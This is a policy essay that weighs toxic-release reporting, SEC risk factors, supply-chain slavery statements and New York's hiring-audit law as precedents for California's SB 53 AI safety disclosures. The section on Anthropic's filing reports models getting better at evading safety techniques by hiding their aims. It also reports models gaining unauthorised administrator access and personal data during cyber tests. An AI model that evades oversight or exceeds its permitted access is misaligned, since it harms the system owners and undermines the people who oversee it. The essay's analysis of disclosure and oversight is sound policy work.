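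The law covered manufacturing plants with at least ten full-time employees that handled more than a set amount of a listed chemical. Each year, these plants had to report on a standard form how many pounds of each chemical they had released into the air, into water or onto land, or sent elsewhere for disposal. Most of these releases were deliberate and legal. The EPA put the results in a public database. The list grew from about 300 chemicals to more than 600.

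In 1985 Representative Henry Waxman estimated that American industry released 80 million pounds of toxic chemicals into the air each year, and industry denounced the figure as paranoia. In their first disclosures, companies themselves reported a total of 2.7 billion pounds. Graham and Miller credit these revelations with adding momentum to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which imposed new controls on toxic emissions. Disclosure had supplied evidence for a new law within a few years.

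*Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that journalists and investors also responded to the first public release of the data, in June 1989. The higher a company's figures, the more likely newspapers were to write about its pollution. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock-market value on the day of the release, after allowing for normal market movements.

The stock-market result is weaker than it looks because studies of this kind usually treat each company's share price as separate evidence. The EPA published every company's figures on the same day, so other news that day could have moved many of the shares together. *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions* (Bui, 2005) corrected for this in a study of oil companies and found no significant loss in share value. That may not hold for other industries, and it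 does not affect Hamilton's finding about newspapers.

The inventory also put pressure on companies from within. Executives had to add up the releases from all their plants and sign the annual reports, and many were seeing a national total for the first time. Outside the companies, the advocacy group Environmental Defense launched a website called Scorecard in 1998, which initially cost about $450,000. Visitors could enter a postcode to see the polluters in their county, rank them and send a ready-written message to a company's president. Almost immediately, the head of the chemical manufacturers' association warned members that they would have to make further cuts.

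### Whether pollution really fell

Between 1988 and 1999, reported releases of the chemicals listed throughout that period fell by 46%. Most of the decline came in the first five years, when companies could still make cheap and easy changes. It is open to question whether the figures are accurate and whether the inventory caused the decline. If both were true, this would be one of the most impressive results any disclosure law has achieved.

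Companies did not measure most of their releases. To keep costs down, the law let them estimate the amounts and choose among several methods. Companies could also make what Graham and Miller call "paper changes". For example, a plant might report a process as recycling one year and reclassify it the next as part of production, which it did not have to report. One study they cite attributed half of the reductions in reported waste from 1991 to 1994 to such changes. Changes in estimation method could also make a company look worse. When the pulp and paper industry adopted new ways of estimating methanol emissions in 1994, some plants' figures rose tenfold.

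The EPA checked few of the toxic release figures. Bui notes that its quality surveys covered about 50 of more than 20,000 plants at a time, and that the public had essentially no way to verify the data.

Researchers can check self-reported figures against measurements that the companies do not control. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the air emissions that plants reported with readings from EPA pollution monitors. The monitors did not always show the large drops that plants reported. Monitors also detect pollution from traffic and other sources, so a mismatch does not prove that any particular plant misreported.

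De Marchi and Hamilton's second test used Benford's law, under which about 30% of the numbers in many naturally occurring data sets begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. People who guess or invent figures tend not to reproduce this pattern. Where the monitor readings followed a similar pattern, with higher first digits less common, de Marchi and Hamilton expected the companies' reports to do the same. The reports for lead and nitric acid, both heavily regulated, did not, which suggests that plants were giving inaccurate estimates. The test cannot show whether they were lying or careless. Lead reporting may have improved since then, judging by the title of a later study by Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014), *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*.

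Some of the fall was certainly real. Bui found that oil refineries became substantially cleaner after 1987, and not by switching to unlisted chemicals or changing what they produced. But much of the improvement seems to have been a by-product of ordinary regulation. Refineries that spent more on controlling other air pollutants, which the law did limit, also released fewer toxic chemicals. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own targets for reducing toxic releases. Bui concluded that if disclosure did cause companies to clean up, it most probably did so through state and local governments that used the data to regulate more strictly.

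So the inventory probably helped, though by less than 46%, and it helped partly because officials who could impose limits read it. A state that publishes AI safety documents without giving anyone similar powers should expect a smaller effect.

### When a figure changes decisions

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) gives the best-known account of why some disclosure laws work. Its main condition is that the information must become part of decisions people already make. A law that depends on the public taking up a new habit of research will probably fail. *The effectiveness of regulatory disclosure policies* (Weil, Fung and colleagues, 2006) calls this condition "double-sided embeddedness", because the information has to enter the routines of both the companies that disclose it and the people who use it.

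Restaurant grades fit this description very well. Diners see the grade at the door while choosing where to eat, understand it at once, and can compare it with the grade next door. The owner sees the effect on revenue and knows which violations lower the grade. Software licences fail at the first step because almost no shopper opens them.

The toxic release figures fit this pattern less well. People living beside a refinery cannot easily move, and drivers have little reason to care which refinery made their petrol. The most important readers were professionals who could use the figures in their work, such as reporters, campaigners and state regulators.

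Ho and colleagues point out that *Full Disclosure* treated restaurant grading as the model of a successful policy, based on Jin and Leslie's study. The Los Angeles re-analysis therefore complicates the theory. The revenue findings still support the claim that people will use a clear grade if they see it at the right moment. But a figure can change what customers and businesses do without making anyone safer, if it tracks the danger poorly or if the people who produce it become too generous.

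### A figure for AI safety

AI safety has no agreed measure like a hygiene grade, or even like pounds of lead released. Researchers score developers' safety frameworks, but those scores rate the documents rather than the safety of the models. The closest candidates are test results, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests or how well it answers questions about biological weapons. Unlike a pound of lead, which is the same quantity at every factory, a model's score depends on which questions the testers asked, how they worded them, what tools they gave the model and how long they kept trying. Two developers could therefore report the same percentage and mean quite different things by it. Incident counts have the further problem, also found in campus crime reports, that a careful developer finds more to report.

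It is also unclear who would use such a figure. A diner who ignores a C grade is mostly risking their own health, but the victims of an AI-assisted biological attack would mostly be people who had never bought the model, so its customers have little selfish reason to pay more for a safer one. AI is more like a refinery than a restaurant in this respect, and the likely users of a safety figure are regulators, journalists, insurers and perhaps investors.

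A crude figure could still be useful. Pounds of chemicals were a poor measure of danger because the inventory did not adjust for toxicity, but the total of 2.7 billion pounds helped to change the law. California could start with things that anyone can count, such as the number of days that outside evaluators had with a model before its release. That number would be hard to misstate, though it would measure only effort, and a developer could report many days while giving evaluators very little access.

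Any figure that mattered would attract gaming, and the two older programmes suggest what forms it would take:

- **Gentle testing.** Factories could choose their own estimation methods. A developer could likewise test a model with simple prompts and few attempts, and truthfully report a low score for dangerous ability.
- **Fixing only what counts.** A manufacturer could replace a listed chemical with an unlisted one that was just as toxic. A developer could train a model to refuse the kinds of question that appear in a well-known test, while leaving it able to answer the same questions in other forms.
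- **Reclassification.** A company that wanted fewer critical safety incidents could decide that a borderline event did not meet the legal definition, much as factories redefined their waste.
- **Friendly graders.** If county inspectors rounded restaurants up to 90, an evaluator who hopes for another contract from the developer may feel a stronger pull.
- **Moving the activity elsewhere.** The Niskanen Center's *Public disclosure affects emission rates at fossil fuel fired power plants* describes how power plants that had to report greenhouse gases lowered their emission rates, but warns that companies can shift production, and its emissions, to other facilities. An AI developer could keep its riskiest model in-house, where the public reporting duties are lighter.

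Even honest companies are tempted by quick fixes. Graham and Miller found that executives who responded to the toxic release figures mainly wanted to get off the list of top polluters by the next edition. They favoured changes in cleaning and maintenance over slower and costlier product redesigns. Some of the results were substantive, and reported releases of carcinogens fell by 16% between 1995 and 1999, compared with 7% for all listed chemicals. But an annual ranking of AI developers would probably also encourage them to favour work that raised their score within a year over research that might take five.

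The air monitors are the most useful precedent for catching this sort of behaviour because they let researchers check companies' figures without the companies' help. The closest equivalent for AI is outside testing, which covers only released models.

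## Risk factors in company filings

Thousands of people read company filings for a living, unlike software licences or, so far, AI safety frameworks. American securities law is therefore the most encouraging precedent for supporters of AI disclosure. Since 1933, federal law has let a company sell shares in almost any business as long as it tells buyers the truth. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces the rules but does not decide whether the business is sound. Some states were stricter. In 1980 Massachusetts barred its residents from buying shares in Apple's first public offering because officials thought the shares too risky.

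A company must explain the SEC's limited role on the cover of its prospectus, the document that describes a share offering to buyers. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for the AI developer's first public sale of shares, carries the usual notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor vouched for the prospectus, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. SB 53 requires no such notice on a safety framework. Adding one would cost almost nothing and would make the public less likely to mistake a published framework for an approved one.

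### Who does the checking

Independent auditors check a company's annual accounts against its records, using shared accounting standards. Underwriters, the banks that sell new shares, also have to investigate the company reasonably, because otherwise buyers can sue them over a false prospectus. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic had 22 underwriters.

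The company itself faces stricter liability. If its prospectus contains an important falsehood, buyers can recover their losses even if the company made an honest mistake. For annual reports and other later statements, investors generally have to show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly.

Once a company's shares are trading, other people have reasons to read its filings closely. Analysts advise investors on what the company is worth. Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back for less, so they profit from discovering that a company is in worse shape than it looks. When these readers find something important, the share price moves, and executives who own shares gain or lose money.

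The exposure of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in December 2001, began with this kind of reading. In 2000 a Wall Street Journal reporter, Jonathan Weil, questioned how energy traders calculated their profits. The short seller James Chanos saw the article, read Enron's annual report and noticed poor returns and puzzling deals with an entity run by an Enron executive. Chanos bet against the shares and spoke to Bethany McLean, who asked in Fortune in March 2001 how Enron made its money. SEC staff had not reviewed the company's annual reports for several years, and its auditor had approved the accounts. Still, many shareholders lost everything before the truth came out.

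SB 53 has only some of these features:

| | Securities law | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks before publication? | Auditors (accounts only), underwriters, sometimes SEC staff | Nobody has to |
| Who can sue over a false statement? | The SEC and investors who lost money | The Attorney General |
| Does an honest mistake count? | Yes, for the company, if it is in a prospectus | No, if the statement was reasonable |
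| What can it cost the company? | For a prospectus, buyers' losses, up to the offer price of the shares | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Who profits from finding a falsehood? | Short sellers, investors and their lawyers | Nobody directly |

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its IPO, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In theory, a disastrously false prospectus could therefore cost it tens of thousands of times the largest fine for one violation of SB 53. In practice, buyers recover only the losses that the falsehood caused, and most such cases settle for much less.

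The risk factors section is the part of a company filing most like an AI safety framework, and therefore the fairest comparison. In it, a company describes in its own words what might go wrong, and auditors do not verify what it writes. The audited accounts in a filing have no equivalent in AI safety.

### Why the warnings are so vague

Since December 2005 the SEC has required all but smaller public companies to include risk factors in their annual reports, and to update them each quarter if anything important changes. It originally asked for "the most significant factors that make the company speculative or risky". In 2020, to discourage padding, it began requiring companies to add a summary of no more than two pages if their risk section runs past 15, and to put risks that could apply to any company at the end, under the heading "General Risk Factors".

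Companies have good legal reasons to pad their risk factors. A 1995 law protects them from some lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong, if the forecasts came with "meaningful cautionary statements". The law doesn't cover initial public offerings, but courts apply a similar rule to them. Hardly anyone sues over an unnecessary warning, but leaving out a necessary one may be expensive, so lawyers include every risk they can think of.

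A detailed warning may also help competitors, or give a future plaintiff evidence that the company knew about the problem. Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*).

A company risks liability if it describes something as a mere possibility after it has happened. In 2019 Facebook paid $100 million to settle SEC charges that it had told investors for more than two years that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when it already knew that one had. The SEC only had to compare what Facebook wrote with what it knew, without judging whether its privacy controls were any good. California's Attorney General could make the same comparison if a developer wrote that its models "could" evade a safeguard after one had already done so.

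### What investors learn from them

Critics of risk factor disclosures have plenty of evidence. Help Net Security's *The corporate risk factor disclosure landscape* describes a study by the Investor Responsibility Research Center Institute of 50 of the largest American companies, five from each of ten industries. The study found that the companies' disclosures were typically vague, repetitive and of little practical use to investors.

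The problem also got worse. In *The Evolution of 10-K Textual Disclosure*, Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017) used software to sort the text of annual reports from 1996 to 2013 into 150 topics. The typical report roughly doubled in length, to nearly 50,000 words, and became more repetitive, less specific and harder to read. Risk factors were one of three topics that accounted for almost all the growth. New government requirements explained most of the growth, as Ben-Shahar and Schneider would have predicted.

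Yet even padded text can contain information. Campbell, Chen and colleagues (2013) studied the first years of the 2005 rule in *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings*. They found that riskier companies disclosed more risk factors, and that companies gave more space to the kinds of risk they actually faced. A company with legal troubles, for example, wrote more about lawsuits. The disclosures were also reflected in share prices and volatility. They concluded that the SEC had been right to require the disclosures. But investors may have already known about many of the risks, so it is hard to be sure how much they learned from the text.

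Specific risk disclosures seem to be more useful than vague ones. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures*, measured specificity by counting how often companies named people, places, organisations, dates and amounts. Share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better at assessing those companies' risks. The measure is crude, and a company could easily game it by adding names, but anyone could apply it to AI safety frameworks now.

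The most useful information in a company's risk factors may be what changes from year to year. *Changes in Risk Factor Disclosures and the Variance Risk Premium* counted the risk factors that companies added or dropped each year. It used option prices to estimate how unsure investors were about the risks each company faced. Investors tended to be less unsure about companies that made bigger changes, a pattern that simple word counts only partly captured.

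Investors can still miss changes. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) compared American companies' annual and quarterly reports from 1995 to 2014 with the previous versions. Most companies largely repeated themselves. Those that made substantial changes tended to have worse profits and more bankruptcies afterwards, and changes to the risk factors were especially informative. An investor who bet against the companies that changed their reports, and bought those that didn't, could have earned up to 1.88% a month more than ordinary market risks would explain. Prices barely moved when the revised reports came out. The warning signs were public, but investors had to compare two long documents to find them.

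*The Information Content of Risk Factor Disclosures in Quarterly Reports* found a quicker response. Companies that updated their risk factors in a quarterly report had lower share returns around the filing date than companies that did not. One plausible explanation is that quarterly reports need to mention only what is new, so readers do not have to search for it.

If professional investors overlook changes in company filings that could make them money, unpaid readers of safety frameworks will probably overlook some changes too. California could require a developer that changes its safety framework to provide a marked-up copy showing every deletion. This would save researchers some work and make it harder for the developer to drop a promise quietly.

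### Letters from the SEC

SEC staff read company filings, although the SEC does not judge the businesses themselves. After Enron, Congress required staff to review every listed company's filings at least once every three years. When they find a risk factor vague or inconsistent with the company's other statements, they write to the company and ask it to explain or revise the text. The SEC later publishes the letter and the reply.

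The letters also influence companies that never receive one. Brown, Tian and Tucker (2018), in *The Spillover Effect of SEC Comment Letters on Qualitative Corporate Disclosure*, found that companies whose risk factors had drawn no comment revised them more after the SEC wrote to the leader of their industry, a close rival or many of their peers. These companies also tended to make the text more specific to themselves.

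This is encouraging for a state with few experts, because one or two people with no knowledge of machine learning could write to every large frontier developer and ask what it means by testing "where appropriate". SB 53 does not require a developer to answer, but leaving a published question without a published reply would embarrass it.

But SEC staff mostly work from documents, so a similar letter to a developer might produce a clearer description of a test without showing whether the developer ran it properly.

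### Who exposes fraud

Corporate fraud is often exposed by people who aren't responsible for detecting it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the cases exposed by someone other than the company's management, employees exposed 17%, journalists 13%, regulators of particular industries, such as medicines or energy, 13%, auditors 10%, and the SEC 7%.

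Most of these frauds came to light without the SEC, which gives some support to the case for AI disclosure. But industry regulators, who know how a business works, exposed nearly twice as many as the SEC did, and AI developers in California have no such regulator.

Money and access to information explain much of the pattern. Employees can see what outsiders cannot, but those who expose their employer usually damage their careers. In 82% of cases where the employee's name was known, the employee reported being fired, quitting under pressure or losing responsibilities. Whistleblowers in health care can often claim a share of what the government recovers, because much of the fraud is against public programmes. Health care employees exposed 41% of frauds in their industry, compared with 14% for employees in other industries. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers from retaliation but does not pay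 them.

The study counts only frauds that somebody exposed. A later paper by the same economists, *How Pervasive is Corporate Fraud?*, used the collapse of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, to estimate how many remain hidden. Andersen's clients all had to hire new auditors, who had strong reason to check the old accounts carefully. The paper concluded that only about a third of frauds normally come to light.

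False claims about AI safety may be even harder to catch than false financial claims. A company that invents profits will eventually run short of cash, but exaggerated claims about safety testing may go undetected unless there is an accident.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement (S-1) on October 26, 2026. The filing was an unusually good test of whether securities law can get companies to disclose information about AI risk. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section at 69,800 words, more than four times as long as Meta's when it went public. The section is also longer than the typical complete annual report in 2013.

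The most quoted warning in Anthropic's IPO filing was that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The phrase had already appeared in a draft described a month earlier in The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). The warning revealed little new, because Anthropic's executives had been saying such things for years. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. That range would be more useful to a buyer valuing the shares than the filing's statement that AI "could" pose such risks.

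Other passages were more informative, and awkward for a company that sells itself partly on safety. Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims, and that its ability to measure how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions "may decline as a result". It also warned that its models' abilities might advance faster than its safety measures.

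Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, Mills reports, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. The Facebook case suggests why a lawyer would want this in the prospectus. Warning that models might do such things without saying that they already had would have created a legal risk. Anthropic added that it found no evidence of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to evade oversight, but investors had no way to check this.

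The best example of securities disclosure working came a week later. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", meaning that AI is greatly speeding up AI development. On November 2 Anthropic amended its S-1 to add that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, as Rijo reported the next day. In its November 10 filing, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

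The share sale obliged Anthropic to keep a public document accurate, and anyone could see the wording change within eight days. SB 53, by contrast, keeps risk assessments of internal use confidential. Securities law may not fully explain the disclosure. The evaluator METR had published its own estimate of the acceleration on November 5, and Anthropic might have announced the change anyway.

The S-1 also attracted the kind of reader that disclosure depends on. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, a blogger who has long followed AI safety, went through it closely and found most of it repetitious boilerplate, but thought that "the parts that count still count". Those parts included Anthropic's claims that it would lose to its rivals if it did not use AI to speed up its own AI development, and that it would not slow down unilaterally, beyond accepting outside evaluators inside the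 company. Investors want to know what a company will do under commercial pressure, which a safety framework has little reason to discuss.

Mills called Anthropic's S-1 unusually candid, while Mowshowitz thought it substantially played down the danger. Both are right, because Anthropic listed a very wide range of possible disasters but, in Mowshowitz's view, tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

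### Who bears the loss

Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. The offering was the largest ever, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day, even as American share indexes hit seven-month lows. The buyers may have read the warnings and decided that the likely profits were worth the risk, or they may not have read them. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) pointed to the difficulty investors face in weighing the technology's promise against its perils. In either case, the share price reflects what investors expect to earn and doesn't measure how dangerous the models are to everyone else.

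The biggest weakness in comparing company filings with AI safety disclosures is that the victims differ. The people who lose money in a financial fraud are usually those who relied on the false statement, so they have good reason to look for lies and sue over them. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would probably own no shares in the developer. Shareholders' losses stop at the value of their investment, and Anthropic itself warned that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover the damage.

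Some disasters that meet the legal definition of a catastrophe could look small to investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the November 10 terms valued Anthropic at up to $1.4 trillion. SB 53's $1 billion threshold for property damage is about 0.07% of that. Shareholders would still care about a serious accident, but mainly because it would also bring lawsuits, new regulation and lost customers. At the other extreme, a short seller who correctly predicted human extinction could not profit from it.

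Worried shareholders can do little except sell. The founders' special share carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake in the company can appoint most of the board. This arrangement could stop impatient investors from weakening safety, but it also lets the founders overrule cautious ones. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to find out whether the people with authority to pause a release would keep that authority after a missed revenue target, though investors might differ on which answer they want.

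Chakravorti proposes that Anthropic file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", covering the harm its products could do to everyone else. Anthropic would have to explain, among other things, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. The idea fits Anthropic's legal form because a public benefit corporation must weigh the interests of people affected by its conduct as well as those of its shareholders. Delaware law already requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served those people, and Chakravorti complains that Anthropic's disclosures describe its efforts instead of results. A new statement would probably have the same flaw unless the people it was written for could sue when it was false.

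## Supply-chain statements and New York City's hiring-algorithm law

Some laws already require companies to report on harm to people other than their shareholders and customers. California and Britain require large companies to publish statements about forced labour in their supply chains. New York City requires employers to test whether their hiring software favours one sex or ethnic group over another and to publish the results. Like SB 53, all three laws specify what companies must disclose but set few standards for their conduct.

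The results have been poor. Some companies published nothing, some published statements with almost no content, and some published figures that officials could not, or did not try to, assess. Expert staff would have helped with only some of these problems.

### Slavery statements in California

The California Transparency in Supply Chains Act, passed in 2010, applies to retailers and manufacturers that do business in the state and have worldwide receipts of more than $100 million. According to FashTrax's *California Transparency in Supply Chains Act (CTSCA)*, they must disclose their efforts, if any, to keep slavery and human trafficking out of their direct supply chains. The law covers five subjects: checking the supply chain for risks, auditing suppliers, having suppliers certify that they obey the law, holding the company's own staff and contractors to its standards, and training. Mintz's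 *When Transparency Is Not Enough* (2015) notes that a company must disclose whether its audits are independent and unannounced.

But the words "if any" mean that a company with no policy against slavery can comply by saying so, as Samuel (2016) explains in *Human Trafficking, Corporate Liability, and the Courts*, a commentary from the campaign group Human Rights First. A series of consumer class actions in 2015 made clear that companies also do not have to disclose trafficking they have found among their suppliers. The state's Attorney General issued guidance that year asking for more detail, such as whether an outside body does the checking and whether the company considers the risks from labour brokers, but the guidance is not binding (Faegre Drinker, 2017).

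The Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Supply Chain Transparency Laws* reports that five years after the act passed, less than a third of the companies it covered had published everything it required. The fruit company Dole had not posted a statement at all, which breaks the law. Caterpillar, Hyundai Motor America and Krispy Kreme reported that they made no effort to evaluate and address the risks of slavery and trafficking, an admission that is embarrassing but lawful.

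In *The Limitations of Supply Chain Disclosure Regimes*, Chilton and Sarfaty (2017) describe these laws as a response to a regulatory gap that often lets companies escape responsibility for abuses by their suppliers abroad. Disclosure can close this gap only if readers can tell a careful company from a careless one. The California statements make this hard. A company that sends investigators to farms without warning and one that sends a questionnaire to a supplier's head office can both write that they "verify" their supply chains. Their answers about unannounced audits would help a reader distinguish them, but companies don't have to say how many audits they carried out or what the audits found.

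As with campus crime reports, a candid company can look worse than a careless one. The clothing company Patagonia openly says that trafficking persists in its supply chain despite years of effort, yet the Council on Foreign Relations notes that Patagonia's customers keep buying. This should reassure companies that are afraid to be frank. But it also suggests that shoppers don't pay much attention to such statements, in which case a company that does nothing about trafficking has little to fear from shoppers either.

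### Eleven years of section 54

Britain copied the idea in section 54 of the Modern Slavery Act 2015, which requires organisations with an annual turnover above £36 million to publish a statement every year. The act suggests topics that a statement "may" cover. According to Travers Smith's *Modern Slavery Act*, a company can lawfully cover none of them, there is no deadline for publication, and the government has never enforced the section. Shoosmiths' *Modern slavery reporting* adds that a company may state that it has taken no steps.

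An independent review for the Home Secretary in 2019 estimated that over a third of eligible firms were not complying. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, *Independent Review of the Modern Slavery Act*, businesses and campaigners largely agreed that the reasons were the lack of enforcement and penalties, and confusion about what the law required. A shortage of officials who understood forced labour was not among the main reasons they gave.

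A House of Lords committee reviewed the act again in 2024. BIICL's *Strengthening transparency in supply chains in the Immigration and Asylum Bill* reports that the government accepted most of the recommendations from both reviews but at first acted only on those that needed no new law, for example by updating its guidance in 2025. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights asked for legislation that July, and in October the government promised to review a "range of measures", according to LexBlog.

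On June 30, 2026, the government finally introduced an Immigration and Asylum Bill that would make the topics compulsory and require statements to be accurate. Osborne Clarke's *UK Immigration and Asylum Bill transforms modern slavery reporting by businesses* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at £1 million or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £10 billion could face a fine of £100 million, while SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation is the same for every large developer. But the bill would not require companies to look for forced labour. GoodCorporation's *UK Modern Slavery Act reporting set to become more demanding* explains that in some circumstances companies could still report that they had not taken a step, if they gave a reason.

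In the *Immigration and Asylum Bill policy brief* (2026), the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner welcomed the stronger duty but said it "needs to go further" because Britain was becoming a dumping ground for goods made with forced labour.

Supporters of disclosure could cite the bill as proof that a weak law can lead to a stronger one. But the bill took eleven years, and the reviewers' evidence may not have been decisive. Travers Smith attributes the recent increase in legislation, in Britain and elsewhere, to American threats to impose tariffs on countries that do too little about imports made with forced labour.

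### A bias audit with no pass mark

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, covers automated employment decision tools, meaning software that plays a large part in choosing whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results, and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023 and can seek penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

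The city also settled on a formula, which AI safety lacks. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) illustrates it with 100 men and 100 women who apply for a job. If the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women, their selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate, which gives the women an "impact ratio" of 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. For software that scores people without selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

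Federal officials have long used the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that treats a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose software produced a ratio of 0.3 would satisfy the law by publishing that figure, although the employer might well be breaking other laws against discrimination.

### Why silence proves nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers complied. They recruited 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a determined job applicant might. In October and November 2023, the students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the sampled employers hire Cornell graduates, so the sample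 may not represent shops or warehouses.

Wright and colleagues argue that nobody outside the companies can know whether the roughly 95% of these employers that appeared to break the law actually did. Under the city's rules, the law covers hiring software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human recruiters. An employer that counts the software's score for 45% of the decision and an interview for 55% does not need an audit, but an employer that uses the same software and reverses the weights does.

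Researchers can count the employers that have complied but cannot say how many of the rest should have, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website might not use software the law covers, might have decided that its software falls outside the definition, or might never have heard of the law. It might still be looking for an auditor, or it might have commissioned an audit and kept the result private. Employers can also send notices to candidates directly, and some post their documents where hardly anyone will find them.

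When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. This is the study's clearest example of the law changing what an employer did, though it does not show whether applicants got fairer treatment.

Employers also have a good reason to interpret the law narrowly. An audit with a poor result could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues calculate that fines for a year of non-compliance would total at most $547,500, assuming one violation a day. A discrimination case can cost far more, so a lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fines.

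The published results look suspiciously good. Of 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, only nine were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths test. Yet auditors told researchers on a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail that test. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had published an audit with two ratios below 0.8 but took it down before the students began searching. This is what one would expect if employers were hiding bad results, though it does not prove that they were.

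### Audits that are hard to use

Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for every audit published by early November 2024. They found 116 in 44 reports, including audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The city kept no public register. Some employers and auditors posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, so the old results disappeared unless somebody had saved a copy.

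Many of the audits left out information that could have changed the result. Applicants don't always state their sex or race, and the standard calculation ignores those who don't. Suppose that software advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio for women is 0.9, above the 0.8 that the four-fifths rule requires. Another 50 applicants don't state their sex, and the software advances only five of them. If all 50 were women, the true rate for women would be 50 out of 150, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. A reader of the audit can't rule out this worst case. When Gerchick and colleagues allowed for missing data, they found that many of the tools could violate the four-fifths rule.

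They also criticise audits that combined data in opaque ways, relied on test data, or used measures that did not match how employers used the software. City rules let auditors leave out groups that made up less than 2% of the data, because small samples give unreliable results. Wright and colleagues found that the audits omitted 20% of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) identifies a broader difficulty: even with an agreed formula, the city left auditors to decide how to examine an algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

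### What the city missed

Vilda Vera Mayuga, then the head of the department that enforces the law, told city councillors that the department "is not a subject matter expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination issues" and had received no new resources to make up for its lack of expertise (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). The department had not received many complaints about the law, and Mayuga said it would continue to put education first.

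A low number of complaints is poor evidence that employers are obeying this law. Applicants rejected by software usually learn about the software from the notice that the employer is supposed to send. Without that notice, they don't know there is anything to complain about, so the employers that disclose least may attract the fewest complaints.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits government bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller's staff re-examined 32 companies that the department had already checked, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, an account from a consulting firm that advises employers on hiring law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had found one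 problem. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations in the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, their data and methods, and public posting. Nobody has established how many of the 17 were real violations.

The department had taken the 32 names from work by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had looked for employers with published audits. Outside researchers had done much of the department's searching, as supporters of disclosure hope they will. But this meant that the department did not check the far larger number of companies that had posted nothing.

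The complaints system barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law.

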